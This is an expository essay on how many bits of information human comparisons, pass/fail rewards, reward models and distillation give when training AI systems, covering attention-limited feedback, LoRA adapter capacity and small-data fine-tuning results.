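Giving the answer takes very little of the four seconds. In the lamp experiments, people gained about one bit every 0.2 seconds, so choosing between two keys should take only a fraction of a second. People spend the rest of the time working out what happened in the clips. Christiano and colleagues noticed that with very short clips, trainers needed a while to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time per comparison grew roughly in proportion to the clips' length, so they looked for the shortest clips for which this was still true.

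Text makes the imbalance worse. In HelpSteer3-Preference, an average pair of chatbot responses and the conversation before it total about 6,000 characters. At one bit per character, the trainer takes in roughly 6,000 bits and gives back at most one.

Some judgements are slow even when there is hardly anything to read. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people online as they judged whether single words were positive or negative. From a model of the response times, they estimate that each label takes 4.37 seconds, although most words take less than half a second to read. The rest of the time is presumably spent deciding and preparing for the next question.

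A faster way to enter the answer would therefore save little time. Zheng and Meister make a similar argument about brain implants, which they expect to carry about 10 bits a second, no more than speech over a telephone. Giving the trainer less to watch could save much more time, but the trainer might then miss what matters.

### When the trainer overlooks the difference

The simplest models of noise assume that trainers slip at random, at the same rate on every pair. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing lets the reliability of an answer depend on how easy the difference is to notice. The log odds of choosing A over B (the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other) are

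$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta+\beta\Delta.$$

Δ is how much better A is, as the trainer would judge it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, sets how strongly that difference affects the trainer's choice. The default η is a pull towards one of the two for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its confident tone. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

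The idea behind β comes from economic theories of rational inattention, in which people study their options only as long as a better choice is worth the effort. The more effort it takes to find the relevant evidence, the smaller β becomes.

Suppose an owner compares two ways of loading the dishwasher that are almost equally good, with Δ = 0.1 and β = 1. The owner picks the better one 52.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose one load has a plastic lid next to the heating element, where it will melt. An owner who saw the lid would strongly prefer the other load, so Δ is 2, but the lid is barely visible in the video, so β is only 0.05. The owner again picks the better load 52.5 per cent of the time. With full attention (β = 1), the figure would have been 88 per cent.

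Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model gives both pairs the same small difference in score. This is correct for the close pair, but for the hidden pair it means that the learner will be almost as likely to melt lids as not. A fluent but subtly misleading chatbot response poses the same problem, as does a plan whose harms appear only much later.

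### Information falls with the square of attention

When attention is low, the probability of a correct answer is only about βΔ/4 above one half. The information in an answer depends on the square of that difference, so halving β cuts the information to about a quarter. If A is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than B, and there is no default, an answer provides 0.16 bits at β = 1, 0.044 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.0018 bits at β = 0.1.

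Xing also derives a minimum number of answers. Suppose the learner knows that the two attempts differ by δ but not which is better, and it must have at most a probability α of getting this wrong. The number of independent answers n must then satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

With a 5 per cent chance of error, the numerator is 3.24. Whatever method it uses, the learner needs at least 4 answers when βδ is 1 and at least 324 when it is 0.1. Taking the majority verdict requires 11 answers and about 1,080 answers respectively, which take 44 seconds and 72 minutes at four seconds per answer. If β is zero, no number of answers is enough.

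The calculation treats β as known, but the learner can't work it out from the answers, which depend only on the sum η + βΔ. More answers of the same kind give a more precise estimate of that sum, but they don't show whether a difference is small or trainers overlook it. They also don't show whether trainers prefer a response for its quality or because of a default such as a liking for long responses.

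Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three options and C the worst, and most trainers choose the better option in every pair. They prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent. A's advantage over C is the largest of the three but is hard to notice. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair still ranks B above A, because B's clear win over C raises its score more than A's two narrow wins raise A's.

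### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

The pattern in the three-option example can be detected in data. If every option had a single score, the log odds around any loop would add up to zero, because going from A to B to C and back to A returns to the same score. In the example, they add up to 2. Xing looked for such loops in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two AI models.

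After removing ties and pairs of models with too few votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. The analysis split the log odds into a part that a single set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the total, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in 2,000 simulations in which each model had one score and votes varied only by chance. Chance alone would rarely produce a share as large as 4.2 per cent (p = 0.008).

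Xing cautions that this does not show that attention is the cause. The votes pool different people and different kinds of question, which can create loops by itself, and the website chose which models to pair. The evidence also weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. Coding questions had the largest excess of loops, as we would expect if loops arise because answers are hard to evaluate, but mathematical questions had no excess. Neither result is reliable, because few pairs of models had enough votes on any one kind of question.

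After a correction for chance, ignoring the loops and using the best single set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. But visitors may still often overlook things. A model that always sounds more confident than it should gains votes against every opponent, and a higher score reproduces that advantage without creating any loops. The test can only detect attention or defaults that vary from pair to pair in ways that no set of scores can fit.

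A laboratory experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel shows β more directly. In each of 31,854 trials, one of 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. Xing found that β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across the 25 people. For bars one step apart, if each is equally likely to be closer, an answer from the least sensitive person gives 0.04 bits and one from the most sensitive gives 0.66 bits. Eyesight and effort contribute to these differences, as well as attention.

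People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. Each extra second spent looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. This could be a default, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Response times also provided 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, while the choices provided almost none. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. *ResponseRank* relies on this link between response time and the size of the difference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference of a group of anonymous people with different tastes. It is less clear whether response times can also expose a hidden difference.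 Both bars were in full view, whereas an owner who never notices the plastic lid might answer quickly or slowly.

### Rules that people follow but can't state

If trainers could say what they were looking for, the learner wouldn't have to infer it from their choices. Suppose a user wants a chatbot to follow one of 1,000 equally likely style rules. Identifying the rule takes about 10 bits of information, which the user can convey in one sentence if the chatbot understands it. A comparison between chatbot responses typically yields 0.36 bits, so the user would need at least 28 comparisons to convey the same rule. At four minutes of reading per comparison, that would take almost two hours.

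Trainers often can't put their judgements into words. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that experts are good at complex judgements but struggle to name the features and reasoning behind them, which is one reason engineers often ask them only for labels. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem with numbers: people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. For example, someone can recognise a good backflip without being able to say how many points it deserves or which angle of the leg made it good.

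The reasons people give for a choice may not be the ones that decided it. Psychologists study this with choice-blindness experiments, which present people with an option they rejected as if they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied the method to preference data and found that trainers did not notice the swap. Reward models trained on the resulting inconsistent labels also showed no visible change in the usual measures of their quality.

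Trainers who don't notice that their choice has been swapped for its opposite can't reliably explain the rule that produced it. They may still have had a reason for the original choice, and may have forgotten the choice because it mattered little to them. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends, among other remedies, asking trainers to set out their criteria before they choose. That may make their choices more consistent, but it requires the kind of explicit rule that experts find hard to provide. It could also lead trainers to judge by whatever is easiest to put into words.

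### The trainer can't see what the learner has understood

Even a trainer who can explain every rule has to decide which one to explain. Suppose a dishwasher owner has 20 rules and the robot has already learned 19 of them. If the owner knows which one is missing, one explanation is enough. If the owner doesn't know and explains the rules in random order, it takes 10.5 explanations on average to reach the missing one, and only that one teaches the robot anything. Unless the robot shows that it has understood, the owner won't know when to stop and will probably explain all 20.

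Woodward and colleagues point out that engineers often collect demonstrations and define rewards before training begins, when the trainer knows least about what would help. But people usually teach one another by watching what the learner does and responding to it.

To test whether machines could learn this way, Woodward and colleagues trained two programs together on a small grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only the first program was told which kind to collect, so the second was missing one bit of information. Both could see the whole grid, and the first lost points whenever it moved. Together they averaged 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the first program alone and 4.0 when the second was also told at the start. The first program had learned to convey the missing bit with little movement. In another version of the game, people took the first program's role and scored significantly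 higher with the assistant program than alone. But the assistant had been trained on many similar tasks, so it only had to work out which kind of object to collect.

### Trainers change their feedback as the learner improves

Trainers who can see the learner's progress adjust their feedback to it, which creates a different problem. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the forbidden squares, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

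People praised or punished the same step depending on what they had come to expect from the dog. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, the strongest punishment, and 50, the strongest reward. For the first step of the detour in the third round, the average was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

A learner that treats each piece of feedback as a fixed score for the action will therefore receive contradictory data. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest reading feedback as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner would normally do. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. While the learner nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and earns praise. Its advantage falls to about −5 once the learner nearly always picks the best, so the same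 action then earns punishment. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as it becomes a habit, which would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less and less feedback over time, though they may also have been getting tired.

MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading and used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. COACH uses the trainer's number directly to update the policy, so praise makes the recent action more likely and silence leaves the policy unchanged. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, but people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to an event. The robot had therefore made between 6 and 24 further decisions by the time feedback arrived, so the program has to assume a delay and spread the feedback over several decisions.

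The theory requires the trainer to know the learner's policy, but a person can only estimate it from what the robot does. If a robot gets a corner right by luck, the trainer may conclude that it has learned the corner and stop giving praise too soon. Some trainers may also give feedback in forms other than advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses COACH with three kinds of feedback, including advantages, and finds that the algorithm can perform below the best possible level with each. The paper also proves that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

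Shifting expectations affect comparisons less, because the trainer judges two attempts against each other rather than against what the learner usually does. But the trainer can't choose what to give feedback on. For example, an owner who realises that the robot hasn't understood what to do with cracked glasses can't correct it until a cracked glass appears in one of the clips.

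## How much of the feedback does training use?

After a trainer answers, a program fits a reward model to the answers and trains a policy on the model's scores. Neither step can add information about what the trainer wants, and both can lose some.

### Processing an answer cannot add information

Let T be what the trainer wants, A the trainer's answers, R the reward model that a program fits to them, and π the policy that results from practising with the reward model's scores. The reward model depends on the trainer's wishes only through the answers, and the policy depends on them only through the reward model. The data-processing inequality states that in such a chain

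$$I(T;\pi)\le I(T;R)\le I(T;A).$$

To see why, count the information that the answers and the reward model together contain about T. Starting with the answers gives one sum, and starting with the reward model gives another:

$$I(T;A)+I(T;R\mid A)=I(T;R)+I(T;A\mid R).$$

The term I(T;R|A) is the information the reward model adds about the trainer when the answers are already known. It is zero because anyone with the answers could fit the same reward model, apart from the effect of random numbers used in training, which have nothing to do with the trainer. So I(T;R) equals I(T;A) minus the information lost in fitting the reward model, and that loss can't be negative.

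Suppose a dishwasher owner gives ten yes/no answers, and a reward model trained on them scores a million simulated loads. Together, the scores contain at most 10 of the 13.3 bits in the owner's preference. About ten of the 10,080 possible preferences will still fit the answers, however long the robot practises.

The inequality limits only the information that comes from the answers. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which already contains a lot of information about what people like. If that information makes one of the ten remaining preferences much more likely than the others, the robot may well load the dishwasher correctly, with the missing 3.3 bits coming from the pretraining data.

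A better algorithm also can't recover information that the answers never contained. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* warns against the common shortcut of treating pairs on which trainers split evenly as the most informative. An even split gives each label the maximum entropy of one bit, but labels chosen by tossing a coin would have the same entropy and carry no information about the pair.

### Why a reward model can still help

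Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Training with a reward model often works better, even though the extra step can only lose information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

Training a policy directly on comparisons and training it through a reward model provably lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, as long as the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. An experiment then compared the two methods on a summarisation task, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimisation method. In the version with a reward model, the learner wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the learner trained on the best and the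 worst. This version produced better summaries, according to an AI judge. It even improved a policy that had already trained directly on the same comparisons.

That improvement required no new human answers, so direct training must have left some of the available information unused. Using nearly three times as many prompts hardly improved the results. This counts against one explanation Swamy and colleagues considered, that the extra summaries simply make the search easier, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the puzzle already had only one solution.

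Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging behaviour is simpler than producing it, though they treat this as the hypothesis that best survived their tests, not as proven. In a maze, a few examples are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Learning the policy directly requires examples that show the best direction from every square. Training a reward model first finds a simple rule for judging, and the learner then only has to consider policies that do well by that rule. One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

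None of this violates the data-processing inequality, which concerns the amount of information, regardless of whether the learner can use it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) makes the same distinction between delivered and usable information. For example, an encrypted recipe that comes with its key contains as much information as the decrypted recipe, but a cook without a computer can use only the decrypted one.

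### Being told the answer, or only pass or fail

A learner can also gain little because the feedback itself contains little information. Suppose the learner gives the right answer to a maths problem with probability p. If someone tells it the right answer, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. If it attempts the problem and learns only whether it passed, it gains at most H(p) bits on average, where H is the same entropy formula as for a trainer's error rate.

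| Chance of success | Told the right answer (bits) | Told pass or fail (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

If 1 in 1,000 attempts passes, a pass gives the learner 10 bits of information, but each failure gives only 0.0014 bits. The learner is like someone playing twenty questions who only guesses specific objects.

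The right answer always reveals at least as much on average as a pass-or-fail verdict, because anyone who knows it can work out whether an attempt would have passed. The formulas seem to show the opposite when p is above one half: at p = 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for the right answer and 0.47 for the verdict. These figures aren't comparable, because 0.15 bits is the surprise only when the learner's favourite answer turns out to be right, while 0.47 is an average over passes and failures.

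The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small test of the difference, in which a simple network had to memorise one number out of 10, 100 or 500. When shown the number, the network needed two rounds of training, whatever the range. With only pass or fail, it needed 19, 129 and 599 attempts, more than random guessing would take on average. Rewarding it for getting closer to the number worked even worse. It then needed 7,004 attempts for the range of 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 for the larger ranges, which the post attributes to the network getting stuck on answers that earned partial credit. A version with language models mostly failed to learn at all, so this evidence covers only very simple networks.

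A learner may spend most of its training at low success rates, where each attempt yields little information. Suppose each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of computing. A learner that goes from 1 success in 100,000 attempts to 1 in 10 then uses three quarters of its computing before it reaches 1 in 100, and until then an attempt yields at most 0.081 bits on average. Choosing problems that the learner solves about half the time avoids this, as does having it play against an equally good opponent.

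### About one bit per attempt

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company, applies this reasoning to whole training runs. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. After each attempt, or episode, these methods raise or lower the probability of every action in it, in proportion to the attempt's advantage. The update is a product,

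$$G=S\times \mathrm{Adv},$$

where S records how a change in each of the network's parameters would affect the probability of the attempt, and Adv is the advantage. For a network with 8 billion parameters, S contains 8 billion numbers. But the program can compute all of them without any feedback, so only the advantage depends on the reward. By the data-processing inequality, the update contains no more information about the reward than this one number does. If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, however long the attempt was.

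In supervised training, every token of a recorded solution is a label. Language models typically have a log loss of about one bit per token, so a 5,000-token solution provides about 5,000 bits, while a pass/fail score on an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit.

Thinking Machines Lab tested a consequence of this difference. If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a very small change to the network should be enough to store it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes such changes by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small addition, called an adapter. For each table of weights, a rank-1 adapter trains one column and one row of numbers and adds their product to the table. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Higher ranks use more columns and rows.

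A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can store about 6 million bits. The experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt.

On two sets of maths problems, the rank-1 adapter did as well as training the whole network. In supervised training, low-rank adapters matched full training on smaller datasets but fell behind on larger ones, and the lowest-rank ones fell behind soonest. Both results fit the idea that an adapter works until it reaches its capacity.

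They don't prove it, because a small adapter might also be enough if the network already knows most of the maths and needs only a simple change. The results also depend on how engineers run the training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that adapters of high enough rank suddenly collapsed during reinforcement learning, and attributed the difference from Thinking Machines Lab's results to batch size, training length, learning-rate schedule and other settings combined. High-rank adapters have more room than low-rank ones, so a lack of room can't explain the collapse.

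The figure of 320,000 bits is probably too high as well. *sft v rl* (2025), another blog post, points out that when a problem has a single right answer, all attempts that end in the same answer get the same score. K attempts give at most K different answers, and either one of these is right or none is, so the scores have at most K + 1 possible patterns. With 32 attempts per problem, this limits the information about the right answer to log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, and the total for 10,000 problems to about 50,000 bits.

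### Information per token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gains from training with how much computing that takes. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, gaining at most about 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one pass/fail score, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, the estimate is about a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token.

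These figures are upper limits on what a model can gain, and they treat all bits as equally useful. *sft v rl* summarises an objection from Ahmad Beirami that the comparison exaggerates what supervised training teaches about the task. If the learner solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a correct solution provides about 10 bits of information about what counts as correct, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. On this view, the gap between a good example and a pass/fail score depends on how rare success is, not on the solution's length.

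The 10-bit figure also depends on someone supplying the solution. If a program has to find it by letting the learner try 1,000 times and keeping the attempt that passes, the average falls back to about 0.01 bits per attempt.

Rishabh Agarwal replies that an unlikely success should change the network more than a likely one because it provides more information. A pass at one-in-a-million odds provides 20 bits, compared with 3.3 bits at one in ten. This is compatible with a limit of one bit per attempt, because that limit applies to the average over all attempts, including the 999,999 failures expected for each one-in-a-million pass.

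### What it costs to score only the end

Susan Zhang argues, also in *sft v rl*, that the limit comes from giving a single pass/fail score at the end, not from reinforcement learning itself. If a program marks each of T steps right or wrong, the learner can gain up to T bits per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A learner that also learns to predict what happens after its actions could gain much more from each attempt.

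A learner that gets only one score per run may still be able to work out the value of each step by comparing many runs, even though counting bits suggests that one score for a 30-step run is 30 times less informative than 30 separate scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that total scores are nearly as good as step-by-step scores for learners that train on a fixed set of recorded runs, provided the runs include the relevant states and actions often enough. The extra data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps in a run.

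Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, this penalty makes the number of runs needed grow with the fourth power of the horizon instead of the third. For 30-step runs, this means roughly 30 times as many, which matches the estimate from counting scores. If trainers instead choose between two whole runs according to the Bradley-Terry model, the number of runs needed depends on the horizon in essentially the same way, apart from factors that depend on how the model turns scores into choices.

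This holds when the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, but not when a run succeeds only if every step is right. With two options at each of 30 steps and only one correct sequence, a random run succeeds about once in a billion times, and a failure doesn't show which steps were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that in such problems the number of runs needed can double with every additional step, whatever the method. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that, for learners that collect their own runs, total scores are often almost as good as step scores but exponentially worse in some problems.

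### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation provides a score for every token by using a stronger AI model as the judge. As in DAgger, the learner acts first and receives feedback on the states it reaches by itself. For each token in the learner's attempt, the program compares the probability the learner gave it with the probability the stronger model gives it. The learner's penalty is

$$\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{stronger}}(x)}$$

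for token x. If the learner gave a token a probability of 50 per cent and the stronger model gives it 1 per cent, the penalty is 5.6 bits. Tokens that the stronger model considers more likely earn a reward.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a learner that was asked how many ice cubes would remain in a hot frying pan. The learner treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong answer itself received almost no penalty, because it followed naturally from what came before. A pass/fail score would have shown only that the attempt was wrong.

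Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, then distilled the same skill from that model into a fresh copy of the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 training steps, while distillation took fewer than 10 and used 50 to 100 times less computing. The Qwen3 Technical Report had earlier compared the two methods on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

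These savings are large, but far smaller than the difference in bits. Attempts at such problems can be thousands of tokens long, so distillation could provide thousands of times as much information per attempt. Many of the extra bits are probably redundant or concern incidental wording. In the direct comparison, the stronger model had also learned its skill from pass/fail scores. By the data-processing inequality, distillation could not provide more information about which answers are correct than those scores and the stronger model's pretraining had provided, but it made that information much quicker to learn.

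On-policy distillation doesn't always work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that it isn't enough for the teacher to have a higher test score than the learner. The two models also need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the learner has not already seen in training.

A person could hardly replace the stronger model. At two seconds per token, scoring a single response of 1,000 tokens would take 33 minutes.

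### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning still improves language models quickly, as the 70-step run illustrates. One reason may be that a pass/fail score measures exactly what engineers want to improve, while most of the bits in a recorded solution concern something else. To predict the solution, a learner must predict details such as whether its author wrote "so" or "therefore". Training on each of these details changes the network, and together those changes can outweigh the ones from the few choices that determine whether the solution is right.

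This could explain why training a model to copy its own successful attempts often works less well than a policy-gradient method. Both learners receive the same pass/fail scores, so the amount of feedback can't account for the difference. The copying learner is trained to reproduce everything in a successful attempt, including the incidental wording. A policy-gradient method also raises the probability of that wording after a success, but lowers it again when the wording appears in a failed attempt. The irrelevant changes tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts, because a single score doesn't show which tokens mattered.

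A few relevant bits are enough only if the learner already comes close to succeeding. A network that knows no language would almost never write a correct proof, so scoring its attempts would teach it next to nothing. Early game-playing programs that learned from scratch needed enormous amounts of play for the same reason.

Concentrating the information on one skill may also mean less improvement elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas it covers but less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with pretraining. This is a hypothesis about how AI systems generalise, and it can't be settled by counting bits.

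### When a person gives the scores

Most of these experiments used maths problems that a program can check. The program gives a new verdict on every attempt, which could bring new information about which answers are correct. Scores from a reward model can only help the learner make better use of the comparisons the model was fitted to. If engineers fit a reward model to 40,000 comparisons and use it to score 320,000 attempts, the scores can provide at most 40,000 bits of information about what people want. At the typical yield of 0.36 bits per comparison, the limit is about 14,000 bits.

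The limit of 5 bits for 32 attempts applies because a maths problem has one right answer. But a trainer might like any combination of 32 essays, so judging each one separately could yield up to 32 bits.

The evidence from adapters does seem to carry over to human feedback. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter language model was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training only a small adapter (LoRA) matched or slightly outperformed training the whole network. We would expect this if human comparisons provide so little information that a small adapter can store it, but it would also happen if following people's preferences requires only a simple change to a model that already writes well.

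## How can a few hundred answers teach a complicated behaviour?

A few hundred yes/no answers can be enough to teach a complicated behaviour because they only have to single out the right behaviour from those the learner already considers likely. The answers contain no more information than a line of plain text, which is far too little to describe how to do a backflip or hold a conversation.

### Selecting a behaviour instead of describing it

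A diner who orders dish 14 from a menu of 100 gives the cook 6.6 bits of information. That is enough because the cook already knows the recipe. Dictating the recipe would take thousands of bits and produce the same dinner.

In the same way, the information a trainer has to supply depends on the learner's prior. If the learner initially gives the right task a probability of p, the trainer has to supply log₂(1/p) bits. For a prior of 1 in 1,000, that is about 10 bits, or ten error-free answers to evenly balanced questions. This number doesn't depend on the task's complexity, so asking a robot to fold a napkin takes as many bits as asking it to assemble an engine, provided it can already do both and gives each the same prior probability.

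The information a learner needs grows slowly as the prior probability of the right task falls. A task with a prior of 1 in 10³⁰ needs about 100 bits, or at least 280 comparisons at the typical yield of 0.36 bits each. But if the learner gives the right task zero probability, no number of answers will help.

The 900 choices that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip only had to define the goal, which can be described briefly. OpenAI's hand-written reward function for the same trick is about 200 characters long. It multiplies the speed of the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grows with its height, its backward speed and how hard its joints are working. It contains nothing about when to crouch or how to land.

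The simulator, the reward network and reinforcement learning supplied the rest of the information. The simulator determined what each movement did to the robot's body. The reward network tended to give similar scores to similar positions, so each choice also affected the scores of positions the trainer never saw. A table with a separate score for every position would have learned nothing about those. Reinforcement learning then found the movements by trial and error during simulated practice.

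### Four million practice games

Woodward and colleagues built a prior like this on purpose. In their collecting game, an assistant program plays with a partner, also a program, and only the partner is told which of two kinds of object is the target. A game lasts ten steps, and at each step both players can move one square or stay put. They share one score, which rises by a point for each target object they collect and falls by a point for each object of the other kind. The players can't send messages, so the assistant has to infer the target from how its partner moves.

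Because the players share a score, both benefit when the partner's movements reveal the target. In one version, the assistant could see only the squares next to it. It learned to follow its partner until a movement revealed the target, then collected objects by itself. In another version, the assistant already knew the target half the time, so the partner had less reason to reveal it unprompted. When the assistant didn't know the target, it moved into its partner's view, which worked as a question. The partner then stepped closer to an object only if that object was worth collecting.

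Ten people who were new to the research then took the partner's place. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the partner program averaged 4.6 with the assistant. The assistant did worse with people because it sometimes inferred the wrong target from their movements. In 12 per cent of games it collected only the wrong kind of object, and without those games the average rose to 4.7. If it inferred the target correctly in all the other games, it extracted 0.47 bits per game from people's movements, almost half of the one bit it needed.

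People had to supply so little because the assistant had already played about 4 million practice games. These taught it how to play and what a partner's movements usually mean. But people don't always move as the partner program did. Woodward and colleagues found that pairs of programs developed private habits, such as always starting in a particular direction, which differed from pair to pair. They suggest training each assistant with many partners so that it relies less on any one partner's habits.

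### Twenty-six bytes of maths training

Pretraining gives a language model a much broader prior. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* tests how small a change is enough to make such a model better at maths. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has millions of parameters, so the researchers developed a version called TinyLoRA that can have as few as one. It changes a table of weights W to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

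U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest patterns. Each $P_i$ is a small table of random numbers that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many tables of weights can share. Changing one of these numbers shifts the whole network in a direction fixed in advance.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters improved from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, when training could adjust only 13 numbers. Each number takes 16 bits, so the whole change fits into 208 bits. The model made about 90,000 attempts during training (four at each of 7,500 problems, three times over), so the pass/fail scores could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, of which the finished model could retain at most 208.

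Thirteen parameters are far too few to teach a network to read English and do arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do both. The paper suggests that training may mainly have changed the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer, which is known to help with maths. Training the same number of parameters on written solutions, which also contain a lot of incidental wording, reached only 83 per cent.

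The improvement from 76 per cent may look larger than it is. In other tests in the same paper, with a different set-up, the untrained model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, so part of the gain could come from something as simple as the answer format. These tests are better evidence, because most of them used harder problems. Averaged over six sets of problems, training just 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from training the whole network, which raised it to 55.2.

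The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones. All the tests were on maths, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other skills.

A change this small also leaves little room for memorising the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about new problems. The basic idea is the same counting argument as for behavioural cloning. With 208 bits, there are at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model. With 95 per cent confidence, none of them scores better on 7,500 training problems than on new problems of the same kind by more than

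$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20\times 2^{208})}{2\times 7500}}\approx 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. If training could change all 7.6 billion parameters freely, the formula would give far more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

### Learning from a thousand examples, or one

Interest in such small training sets grew after Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses. People judged its responses at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use.

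Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen model on a single maths problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard maths test, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. Almost every problem they tried brought a gain of about 30 points or more, unless the model could hardly ever solve it.

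The feedback in this kind of training contains almost no information. Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer on file was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Every score followed from the fact that 12.8 counted as correct, so more than a million attempts together supplied only that one fact. Because the untrained model gave 12.8 in 6.3 per cent of its attempts, the fact carried about 4 bits of information. Much of the gain didn't require even those bits. When Wang and colleagues gave no reward and only encouraged more varied output, the score still rose by 27.4 points. They attribute part of the improvement to the model learning to format its answers properly.

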